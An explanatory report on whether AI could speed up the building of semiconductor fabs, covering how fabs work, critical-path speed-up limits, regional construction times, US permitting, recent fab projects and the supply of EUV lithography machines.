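# Could AI Speed Up the Building of Semiconductor Fabs?

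## What a chip factory is and what sets its building time

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Fabs are among the most expensive and complex factories in the world, and a chipmaker needs roughly two to five years to build one and start production. Artificial intelligence depends on a small number of fabs. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) attributes 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024 to one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

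AI systems that can plan, do engineering work or direct robots might shorten the time it takes to build fabs. This matters to people who forecast AI progress because software can improve within weeks, while the supply of hardware it runs on depends on how fast fabs are built. If a fab always takes years, the stock of AI chips can grow only as fast as the fabs already under construction allow, however capable AI becomes. If AI could cut that time to months, the additional chips would run more AI, which could build still more chip capacity, creating a chip production feedback loop.

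### How a fab makes chips

Designing a chip and making it are separate trades. Nvidia, for example, designs chips and pays a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. Design is mainly intellectual work, while fabrication is mainly physical work that happens in the fab.

A chip starts as a wafer, usually 300 mm across, which a supplier slices from a bar of very pure silicon and polishes until it is extremely smooth. The fab then repeats the same short cycle on the wafer many times. Li (2023) describes this cycle in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for the central step, lithography. First, one machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, and another coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine then uses light to project a circuit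 pattern from a master copy, the mask, onto the resist, with lenses or mirrors that shrink the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Exposure to light changes the resist chemically, so that a developer washes away some areas and leaves others. Gases or chemical baths then etch the pattern into the wafer. At some layers, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which forms the transistors. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

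A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometres. Li says the whole manufacturing sequence involves thousands of steps and takes more than three months.

With so many steps, tiny losses add up. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips intact, the yield is about 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. This is why chipmakers pay for a cleanroom, the sealed hall in which the wafers travel. According to ASML, the strictest class of cleanroom allows at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nanometres in size per cubic metre of air, and none larger. A modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. Fab builders also hold the air temperature steady, in places to a thousandth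 of a degree, according to Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real*.

A fab's tools are the machines that process and inspect wafers. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a fab typically has 1,200 tools, each costing millions of dollars, on one level of a four-level building. The other three levels serve that one, with fans above it and pumps, power cabinets, pipes and chillers below. Exyte, which builds fabs for chipmakers, works on sites with up to 2,000 tools and well over 100,000 separate connections for power, gases, chemicals, water, exhaust and data. Most of what follows about building time concerns these tools and their connections.

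### From an empty site to full output

Before construction starts, the owner chooses a site, works out how much power, water and gas the plant will need, and applies for permits. This planning accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total cost, according to *End-to-End Manufacturing Excellence*, a summary of an industry panel by the materials supplier Entegris. How long it takes depends heavily on the country. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte told the panel that much of Asia has standard construction codes for fabs, while in Europe and the United States each fab is a custom project that requires repeated exchanges between builder and regulator.

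Construction can start before the design is finished, as long as the permits for that work are in place. According to Paul Fullam of Jacobs Engineering in Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, designers usually release the drawings for foundations and underground works first, then the concrete and steel shell, then the interiors, and last the mechanical and electrical systems that serve the tools. Crews can pour foundations while designers are still drawing pipework. This overlap saves months but carries a risk, because the tools are often still changing during the design phase, and a different tool may need different pipes.

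*Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022), an article for the American contractor JE Dunn, divides the physical work into three phases. The first ends when the shell is closed and its fans can hold the air pressure inside slightly above the pressure outside, which keeps dust from drifting in. In the second, crews run pipes and ducts from the building's mains to the exact points where each tool will connect. They can do much of this work in a workshop while the shell goes up, mounting the piping on racks that are delivered whole. Fullam said that off-site work used to make up 20 to 30 per cent of a project's labour hours and that his customers now want 50 per cent or more.

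The tools are expensive and sensitive to their surroundings, so installing them has to wait until the fab is "ready for equipment". This requires the cleanroom to reach its specified cleanliness and the connection points to pass their checks. Exyte also tests the utilities under load before hook-up, the work of connecting each tool to its supplies. Some preparation under the raised floor can start earlier. Once a tool is in place, it goes through three safety sign-offs in a fixed order. The first covers power and some gases, so that engineers can begin setting up the tool. The second covers chemicals and certain other gases, and the third covers the highly flammable and toxic ones.

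Engineers then qualify the tools, running tests until each tool, and then the whole process, meets its specification. Much of this work can overlap with installation, since one team can qualify a tool while another hooks up the one next to it. But every wafer has to go through every kind of tool its process requires. A fab with 1,199 of its 1,200 tools working may still be unable to finish a chip if the missing tool is the only one of its kind.

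The last stage is the ramp, in which the owner raises yield and output to the planned level. Small changes at this stage can require a lot of work. McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed*, which counts tool installation as part of the ramp, gives the example of a process update that calls for a different corrosive gas in etching, after which the fab may need new chemical cabinets, additional infrastructure and different product tests. Wafers also take a long time to pass through the fab. If an engineer alters an early step and the effect shows only in the finished chip, the result comes about three months later, so a team that waits for each result before making its next change gets around four rounds a year. Engineers can partly get around this by running trials in parallel and measuring wafers partway through, but analysing the results faster does not shorten the time a wafer spends in the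 fab.

### The critical path and the limit on any speed-up

The lead time of an item is the time from ordering it to having it ready for use. A long lead time does not delay construction if the item is ordered early enough to arrive before it is needed. Scarce tools have long lead times. On the Entegris panel, Stephen Rothrock of ATREG, a firm that handles the sale of fabs, spoke of owners reserving them 18 to 24 months ahead. Ordinary building equipment can also be a problem. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, an article on American projects, describes major mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems arriving late even when the builder had ordered well in advance and the supplier had confirmed the order.

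Whether a delay postpones the fab's completion depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. The project can't finish in less time than that chain takes. Losing a week on the critical path delays the fab by a week, while other tasks can run somewhat late without delaying it.

In an invented project, permits and design take 12 months, construction 18, hook-up and qualification 9, and the ramp 9, one after another, for a total of 48 months. The owner orders the tools on the first day and they arrive after 18 months, a year before the building is ready, so the tool order is off the critical path. If AI makes permits and design ten times faster, they take 1.2 months and the building is ready after 19.2 months, still a little after the tools arrive. The whole project then takes 37.2 months, which is 1.29 times as fast.

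In general, let p be the share of the critical path that someone accelerates and s the factor by which they accelerate it. If the old duration is T, the untouched part still takes (1 − p)T and the accelerated part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of programs that can only partly run in parallel. As s grows, p/s approaches zero but never reaches it, so the denominator stays above 1 − p and the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p). In the invented project, p is 12/48, or one quarter. Even if permits and design took no time, 36 months of work would remain, a speed-up of 1.33.

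| Share of the critical path accelerated (p) | Twice as fast (s = 2) | Ten times as fast (s = 10) | Limit, 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Much of the argument about AI and fabs is in effect about the size of p, because when p is small, a more capable AI makes little difference. If AI speeds up a quarter of the schedule tenfold, the overall speedup is 1.29. Making that quarter infinitely fast raises the speedup only to 1.33, whereas speeding up half the schedule tenfold raises it to 1.82.

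The formula uses shares of calendar time along the critical path, which can differ greatly from shares of cost or labour. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, but saving half of those hours would not open the fab any sooner if they all fell on tasks with slack. The critical path can also move. Suppose that the tools in the invented project took 24 months to arrive instead of 18. They would still be early on the original schedule, but if permits and design were instant, the building would be ready after 18 months and would have to wait six more for the tools. The project would then take 42 months, a speed-up of 1.14 instead of the 1.33 the formula gives, because the tool order would have become part of the critical path. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the speed-up. A planner can also shorten a project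 by rearranging it so that one task no longer waits for another. A task that leaves the critical path this way counts in the formula as accelerated without limit, so the upper limit still holds, provided that p includes the task.

### Three versions of the question

"Could AI speed up the building of fabs?" can mean at least three things, and they differ in what they put into p.

In cognitive automation, AI does the design, planning, engineering and paperwork, while people still do the physical work. The share p then covers drawings, permit applications, schedules, fault diagnosis and some of the waiting caused by poor coordination. It excludes building the tools, pouring concrete and the three months it takes to process a wafer. It also excludes the regulator's own review, unless the regulator adopts AI too or the law changes. In its older article, McKinsey estimated that better planning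 and tracking alone could shorten ramps by 20 per cent. The figure dates from the mid-2010s and McKinsey sells this kind of service, but it suggests that coordination takes up a meaningful amount of time during the ramp.

Physical automation adds robots that do the building, assembly and maintenance under the direction of AI, which makes the share p much larger. In an article published by the industry association SEMI, Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska puts the workforce on a large site at around 10,000 people a day and calls skilled labour the biggest constraint on the present boom. Blaschitz told the Entegris panel that a single project can need 500 to 800 welders at its peak, more than many regions have. Enough robots would remove that shortage. They would not shorten process times set by chemistry and physics, and they would shorten the lead times of tools only if they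 also worked in the factories of toolmakers and their suppliers.

The gap between these two versions depends on what delays projects now, and people in the industry disagree about that. Yue, who brings subcontractors into Skanska's projects, points to labour. Blaschitz told the panel that permits and regulation explain most of the difference in building time between the West and Asia. But Semiconductor Digest reported that on another occasion he gave experience as one of the main reasons, saying that Taiwanese crews can work from drawings with half the detail because they build fabs all the time. Cognitive automation could help a good deal if permits are the main obstacle, but much less if the obstacle is a shortage of trained workers.

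The third version is a new manufacturing route, in which AI helps find a way to make chips without today's fabs or tools. Proposals range from different machines for printing circuits to molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by directly controlling where atoms or molecules are placed. The limit of 1/(1 − p) does not apply here, because it assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, and a new route would replace that list. But the new route would also take time, starting with inventing the process, showing that it works at a useful yield, and building the first machines using existing industry.

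### One fab and the whole industry

Finishing a fab sooner is different from making the world's chip capacity grow faster, and the industry can do either without the other.

Semiconductor Digest reported that SEMI expected chipmakers to start building 18 fabs in 2025. Suppose they start 18 equal fabs every year and each takes four years to build. After the first four years, 18 fabs open every year. If the building time then falls to two years and nothing else changes, the industry gets a one-time gain of 36 fabs that open early, and then goes back to opening 18 a year. Companies could instead start 36 fabs a year without building any of them faster, and four years later the number opening each year would double. Owners can also add capacity without a new fab by putting more or better tools into existing buildings or by raising yield. A fab that raises its yield from 60 per cent to 80 per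 cent makes a third more working chips from the same wafers.

The number of fabs that companies start depends on expected demand and money as much as on what builders can do. The memory maker Micron forecasts demand for its chips, then works out how many wafers and how much cleanroom space it will need, according to NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* lists uncertain federal funding and customer demand among the reasons for postponing subsidised US projects, along with concerns about skilled workers and environmental planning. Some owners even finish the shell and leave it empty through a downturn, because installing the tools accounts for about half of a fab's cost. The supply of tools, especially EUV machines, is another limit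 that faster construction would not remove.

The two quantities do affect each other. A crew that finishes a fab in half the time can start its next one twice as soon, so where the supply of crews limits construction, shorter projects allow more fabs to be built. An owner who can open a fab in one year has to forecast demand only one year ahead, and may build plants that would seem too risky on a four-year schedule. In a chip production feedback loop, building time also directly affects the growth rate, because it delays the point at which new chips can help to make the next ones.

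## Construction records: how long fabs take and where the time goes

A widely quoted comparison of fab building times comes from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It uses SEMI's World Fab Forecast database to compare about 635 greenfield projects, meaning new fabs rather than extensions of old ones, that started construction in 1990 or later and were in production by December 2020. The time from the start of construction to the start of production averaged 682 days worldwide, or a little over 22 months.

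Japan built fastest, at 584 days on average. South Korea took 620, Taiwan 654, Europe and the Middle East 690, China 701, the Americas 736 and Southeast Asia 781. The market research firm TrendForce gives the 736-day figure for the United States, but that figure covers the Americas as a whole. VerWey's average for the United States alone rose from 665 days in 1990–2000 to 918 days in 2010–2020, an increase of 38 per cent.

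The greater complexity of newer fabs isn't enough to explain the rise in American construction times. Taiwanese builders faced the same technology, and their average went from 610 days to 703 and back down to 642. In China the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Size doesn't explain much either. The 32 largest Chinese fabs, which can each start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. But American builders were getting less practice, as the number of new fabs in the United States fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s. Chinese builders were getting more, with new fabs there rising from 14 to 95 over the same period.

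VerWey attributes part of the American slowness to permits. His averages are weak evidence for that, because he starts counting when construction starts, and by then the owner already holds the permits needed to begin building. The American average also covers only 22 fabs, so two or three bad projects can change it a good deal. The cut-off date leaves out some of the slowest projects, since a fab begun in 2018 is counted only if it opened by the end of 2020. The true average for recent American projects is therefore probably above 918 days.

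### Before construction starts

Blaschitz presented Exyte's figures, which include time for permits and design, at a SEMI conference in 2025. *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, from Tom's Hardware, gives them by region. The table lists them beside VerWey's averages for 1990–2020, which are converted to months.

| Region | Permits and design before construction (Exyte) | Construction (Exyte) | Total (Exyte) | Construction start to production (VerWey) |
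|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 (all the Americas) |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 (with the Middle East) |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 (all Southeast Asia) |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |

Exyte gives ranges for permits and design, 14 to 20 months in the United States and 6 to 13 in Taiwan, but its totals use the low ends. Either the rest of the design work overlaps with construction, or the totals describe projects that got their permits quickly.

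The two sources also stop counting at different points. According to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, Taiwan's 19 months run from permitting and design to "handover", when the builder passes the fab to its owner. According to Semiconductor Digest, which reported the same talk, the American 38 months end when wafer production can start. VerWey counts until production actually starts.

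The difference in end points could account for half a year or more. VerWey found that American fabs of the 2010s took about 30 months from the start of construction to production, compared with Exyte's 24, and that Taiwanese fabs took 21, compared with Exyte's 13. Crews could plausibly take six to eight months to finish installing and qualifying tools after handover, although the two sources cover different projects and years. Adding Exyte's months for permits and design to VerWey's figures gives roughly 44 months in the United States and 27 in Taiwan. By this rough estimate, an American fab takes about 1.6 times as long as a Taiwanese one, less than the factor of two that Blaschitz gave.

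Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's averages, while Singapore and Malaysia come second in Exyte's. VerWey's data covers three decades and a wider region. He also says that Singapore's government prepares industrial estates for chipmakers, with roads and power already in place, which removes some work from the owner's schedule.

### Why Taiwan builds faster

Exyte's total for the United States is 19 months longer than its total for Taiwan, with 8 of those months added before construction and 11 during it. This is hard to reconcile with Blaschitz's statement to the Entegris panel that permits and regulation explain most of the difference between the West and Asia. Both could be true only if regulation also slows construction considerably, for instance through inspections or limits on working hours.

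Tom's Hardware cites a simpler cause: Taiwanese crews build round the clock, while American and European crews do not. Working round the clock takes many people. If a fab needs 35 million hours of construction work, the middle of Exyte's range, and each worker puts in 170 hours a month, finishing in 24 months takes about 8,600 workers on average, and finishing in 13 months takes about 15,800. Experienced crews need fewer hours, so the real Taiwanese number may be lower, but an American builder trying to match the Taiwanese schedule would need several thousand more skilled workers for the same site.

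Those workers are scarce. In The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026), TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, named the number of available construction workers as one of the "physical constraints" on the company's expansion in Arizona. Exyte expects the United States to need some 60,000 fab construction workers through the end of the decade. The effects of labour, shifts and experience are hard to separate here, because a country that builds fabs all the time has experienced crews and enough of them to staff a night shift. Better software could shorten the 8 months before construction but could not replace those crews on site.

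### Arizona, Kumamoto and Ohio

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to go from ground-breaking to volume production, or about four and a half from the site's announcement. TSMC announced the site in 2020 and broke ground in 2021, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. The fab reached volume production in late 2024, after TSMC had at one point delayed it by a year. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) refers to five years of construction, but that covers the whole site up to July 2026, when the first fab was still ramping up production. Huang said the fab's yields were as good as those of TSMC's main fab in Taiwan, so the slow start caused no lasting process problem.

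TSMC plans to build its later Arizona fabs somewhat faster than the first. According to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, chief executive C.C. Wei said in October 2026 that the second fab's building was complete, tools were going in, and volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan. That leaves up to a year between the first tools and volume production. The third fab broke ground in 2025 and should receive its first tools in September 2027. If the step from first tools to volume production takes about as long as at the second fab, the third will reach volume production in the middle or second half of 2028. That would be a little over three years after ground-breaking, a few months faster than the first fab.

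The company is gaining far more by building in parallel. It broke ground on the fourth Arizona fab in March 2026 and on the fifth in December 2026, before the second had made a chip for sale. Wei said it has nearly 20 fabs in progress worldwide.

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, was built faster than its first one in Arizona. Construction in Kumamoto started in April 2022, and volume production began about 32 months later, at the end of 2024. The two fabs had nearly the same owner and were built in nearly the same years, so comparing them is better than comparing national averages, but the Kumamoto fab makes older kinds of chips that don't need EUV lithography. TSMC expects a second fab there, which will make far more advanced chips, to start volume production in 2028.

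Intel's Ohio project shows that fabs can be delayed for reasons other than slow building. TrendForce recorded a slip from 2025 to the end of 2026. In February 2025 Intel moved the opening again, to 2030 or 2031, because it wanted to spread its spending and wait for demand. A faster builder or a better scheduling system would have made little difference to that decision. Actual fab schedules include deliberate delays like this one, so using them to measure how long construction must take will produce an overestimate.

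### What American law requires

A fab in the United States needs more than one permit. VerWey lists federal rules on air pollution, wetlands, storm water, hazardous waste, historic sites and endangered species, and states and towns add their own. In upstate New York, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries had to wait for two town boards to change their zoning before it could develop its site.

The Clean Air Act has usually been the slowest of these for fabs, because an owner needs a permit before building a large new source of emissions. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 report by presidential advisers that put permitting for larger fabs at 12 to 18 months. Air permits can also cause delays after a fab opens, since new equipment may change its emissions. Intel avoided these delays at its fab in Aloha, Oregon, where a flexible permit approved changes in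 advance as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. Intel made 150 to 200 equipment and process changes under the permit and, by the account VerWey quotes, saved hundreds of business days.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major actions, so a fab built with private money on private land may never come under it. A federal grant can trigger a review, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 offered chipmakers billions of dollars in grants. VerWey warned of this in 2021, citing an average of 4.5 years for NEPA reviews. That average is a poor guide to fabs because it comes from 1,276 environmental impact statements, the most thorough kind of review, for many kinds of federal projects.

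Congress removed much of the problem in October 2024 with the Building Chips in America Act. A fab with CHIPS Act money is now exempt from NEPA review if construction began by the end of 2024, if the federal support is only a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants cover no more than 10 per cent of the cost. The Clean Air Act and state and local rules still apply. Trinity Consultants' *Permitting the Future* warns that a project can still need NEPA review for other reasons, such as who owns the land. In 2025 environmental reviews and local opposition were still holding up a Micron memory fab in New York and an SK hynix plant in Indiana, according to Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'*.

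Much of this time passes while the owner waits for an agency to decide on an application or while neighbours object to it. AI that drafts applications shortens only the owner's part of the work, though it may also avoid a round of corrections.

### The speed-up formula on Exyte's figures

Exyte's figures allow a rough calculation with the speed-up formula. Permits and design take 14 of 38 months in the United States (p = 0.37) and 6 of 19 months in Taiwan (p = 0.32). If AI made this part ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 1.4 + 24 = 25.4 months in the United States and 0.6 + 13 = 13.6 months in Taiwan.

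| Change | US total (months) | US speed-up | Taiwan total (months) | Taiwan speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Permits and design ten times as fast | 25.4 | 1.50 | 13.6 | 1.40 |
| Permits and design take no time | 24 | 1.58 | 13 | 1.46 |
| Construction twice as fast | 26 | 1.46 | 12.5 | 1.52 |
| Permits and design ten times as fast, construction twice as fast | 13.4 | 2.84 | 7.1 | 2.68 |

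Even if permits and design went ten times faster, an American fab would still take longer than a Taiwanese fab does today. Doubling the pace of construction would save about as much time as that tenfold speedup in the United States, and more in Taiwan.

The calculation makes two assumptions that favor AI. First, it treats all 14 months as work that AI can speed up. If an agency's review took 12 of those months and AI did not shorten it, the American total would fall only to 36.2 months, a speed-up of 1.05. Second, it stops at handover. Replacing Exyte's construction time with VerWey's longer count to production lowers the speed-up from permits and design from 1.50 to about 1.40 in the United States and from 1.40 to about 1.25 in Taiwan. Including the ramp would lower it further.

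In another respect, the calculation understates the time AI could save, because it assumes no savings during construction. Better drawings and fewer clashes between trades would save time on site, but we can't tell how much from Exyte's figures. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the fab before anyone builds it. Exyte sells this service and reports that it saved energy and operating costs at a German fab, but gives no figure for time.

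### Fabs and data centres

Data centres for AI take much less time to build than the fabs that make their chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that a new data centre typically takes one to two years. xAI completed Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days. It installed finished chips in an existing factory building. A data centre can start work once its computers are running with power, cooling and network links, whereas the owner of a fab still has to qualify the tools and raise the yield.

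Epoch AI estimated that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years and a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two. An upgrade skips most of the construction, but the owner still waits 12 to 18 months for new tools, then installs them and raises the yield. Upgrades therefore matter more than new fabs for chips needed within three years, and upgrades depend more on toolmakers than on builders.

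Epoch AI started from about three years for TSMC Arizona and the 2.5-year average for American fabs in the 2010s, which VerWey also reports. It then added time for permits and other work before construction, so its total of four to five years is not an independent measurement. The end points are also imprecise, according to a footnote, because the period begins when investors can credibly commit to the fab and ends somewhere between the first chips and full output.

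Epoch AI used these lead times to argue that the growth of computing power for AI will slow. It expected investors to expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns before each further step, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion at once. Small steps need only rented or purchased chips, larger ones need new data centres, and the largest need new fabs, so each tenfold step adds about a year of lead time. If the 2025 trend continued, a single company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030. With the longer lead times, that would happen around 2035.

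The size of this effect depends heavily on whether investors wait for one fab to earn money before funding the next. TSMC has broken ground on a series of fabs in Arizona, which suggests that a chipmaker confident of demand will start its next fab well before the last one earns anything. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large as its best guess and that owners could start applying for permits before they have the money. It adds that robots and AI-made designs might shorten lead times further, but calls this "very speculative" and does not expect lead times to shrink enough to prevent a slowdown.

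### Terafab

Terafab, a joint venture of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, has the most ambitious current schedule. Musk gave no date for the first chips when he announced it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. In October he set a target of volume production by the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", as Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports. A smaller research fab in Austin should make a test chip around the second quarter of 2027. Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). Intel is contributing its newest manufacturing process.

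Sources differ on when construction of the TeraFab started. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites Dodge Construction Network data that list the $16.8 billion first phase as starting in October. A local television report from December, KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County*, gives a construction window from 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028 and quotes a county official who was still reviewing the permit documents. Start dates in fab databases may be just as uncertain. American owners also have a reason to declare an early start, because a tax credit worth 35 per cent of qualifying costs requires construction to begin before the end of 2026.

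Musk's target allows 19 to 22 months from 1 December. That is close to the world average in VerWey's data and about two-thirds of the recent American average, so it is not absurd as a construction time. But VerWey counts only to the start of production, and volume production comes later. Unlike the average fab in his data, Musk's would also be a leading-edge plant whose owners have never run one. The construction window also extends past the production target.

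TSMC, which has more experience than anyone, has a much slower plan for the neighbouring county. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, construction would start in 2027, commercial operation in 2031 and full operation in 2032. The budget spreads spending on the buildings over three years and puts about 65 per cent of the equipment spending in 2030. A consultant's model for the site projects a peak of 18,134 construction workers in 2029. TSMC has not committed to the site, and the slow schedule may be partly strategic, since the company brings its newest processes into production in Taiwan first. As of December 2026, Terafab was a plan with permits under review, but if it meets its date, it will show that an American fab can open in about half the time TSMC allows.

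### Methods nobody has tried

All these records describe human crews using ordinary construction methods. Some of the American time is avoidable, since crews in Taiwan build comparable fabs with 11 fewer months of construction. But for the remaining 13 months, neither VerWey nor Exyte separates the time that materials and test procedures require from the time that crews spend waiting for parts, drawings or each other. How much robots could shorten those 13 months depends on that split, and no one has yet built a fab with robots.

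Past averages can also understate how fast a determined builder can work with existing methods. Judging by ordinary data centres built before 2024, Colossus should have taken a year or two, but xAI finished it in four months using human crews.

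## Equipment supply: how fast lithography machines can be added

Building fabs faster would not make their tools arrive any sooner. For leading-edge chips, the hardest tool to get is the EUV lithography machine, which only ASML sells. ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and these were divided among all the world's leading-edge chipmakers.

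### How an EUV machine works

Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses.

In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how the machine makes this light. The light source releases tiny drops of molten tin, and a laser hits each drop three times. The first two pulses spread the drop out and shape it into a better target. The third, much stronger pulse turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it onwards.

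More mirrors guide the light to the mask, which in an EUV machine is also a mirror, and from there to the wafer. Patel counts about 18 mirrors and similar optical parts in each machine. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers on a precisely curved surface, and a flaw in the layers or the curve spoils the image. Even a good EUV mirror absorbs around 30 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. The number of wafers a machine can expose in an hour therefore depends heavily on the power of its light source.

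The mask and the wafer each sit on a moving platform called a stage. During an exposure, the two stages move in opposite directions so the light sweeps across the mask and prints an area of 26 by 33 millimetres on the wafer. The wafer stage then shifts to the next area and the machine repeats the sweep, dozens of times per wafer. According to Patel, the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. Errors in the parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

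### Who makes the parts

ASML assembles the machine near Eindhoven in the Netherlands, but other companies and sites make most of the difficult parts. Cymer, which ASML owns, builds the light source in San Diego, and the German company Trumpf supplies the laser that drives it. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors. The mask stage comes from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe.

After testing a finished machine, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, puts it back together in the fab and tests it again. Patel says this takes "many, many months". Epoch AI allows 12 to 18 months for delivery, not including reassembly and testing in the fab.

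Every machine needs a complete set of parts, so the slowest supplier sets the pace for all of them:

machines per year = the smallest of (light sources, mirror sets, mask stages, wafer stages, assembly slots)

If Zeiss can make mirrors for only 100 lithography machines a year, doubling the supply of light sources will not raise output above 100. AI that greatly increased output at one supplier's factory would help only until the next slowest factory became the limit.

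### How many machines a gigawatt of AI chips needs

People in the AI industry often measure computing capacity by the electrical power a data centre draws, in gigawatts. Patel calculated how many EUV machines are needed to make one gigawatt's worth of Rubin chips, Nvidia's 2026 generation.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made on a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on an older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory that holds data while the chips work on it. The nanometre figures are names for process generations. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, and about 20 of those passes use EUV, which makes 1.1 million EUV passes for the 3-nanometre wafers alone. Patel puts the total for all three kinds of wafer at roughly 2 million. Nearly all of the remaining 900,000 passes must be for memory, at around five per DRAM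 wafer.

He then assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes per machine per year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of chips made per year. He prices them at about $1.2 billion in total, while a gigawatt of finished data centre costs about $50 billion. The machines are a small part of the total cost, so AI companies are limited by how many ASML makes rather than by their price.

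Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines when Patel made his estimate. If they add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more each year until 2030, they would have about 700. Making a gigawatt's worth of AI chips a year takes 3.5 machines, so 700 could make 200 gigawatts' worth a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about 180 machines, or a quarter of the total. Patel considers that share reasonable for a company of OpenAI's size, but several other companies want similar amounts.

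The supply of lithography machines has not limited AI companies much so far because they could take over capacity that used to make chips for phones and personal computers. Patel thinks this source is running out, since Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer. He expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing in 2028 or 2029.

The 200-gigawatt figure is a rough estimate. Patel assigns all 700 machines to AI, although some will still make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. He also counts machines shipped in 2030 as if they worked all year, when many would still be in crates or in testing.

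His figure of 75 wafers an hour matters more. ASML rates its current standard machine, the NXE:3800E, at 230. The gap is partly because ASML's rating is for a fixed dose of light, and chipmakers often need a higher dose, which slows each exposure. Many installed machines are also older and slower, and Patel says he left speed improvements out of the calculation to keep it simple. But if the average machine processed 150 wafers an hour, 1.7 machines would be enough for each gigawatt, and the same stock could make about 410 gigawatts' worth of chips a year.

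Better chip designs get more computing out of each gigawatt and the same wafer area, so computing capacity can grow faster than the number of lithography machines. AI that designs better chips could therefore ease the shortage without more machines. Chipmakers could also use older processes that don't need EUV. Patel thinks they may do so if computing becomes valuable enough, but he expects those chips to perform far worse, partly because a job split across more chips loses time moving data between them.

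### What ASML plans to make

In March 2026, Patel expected ASML to produce a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. ASML's plans have since exceeded that forecast.

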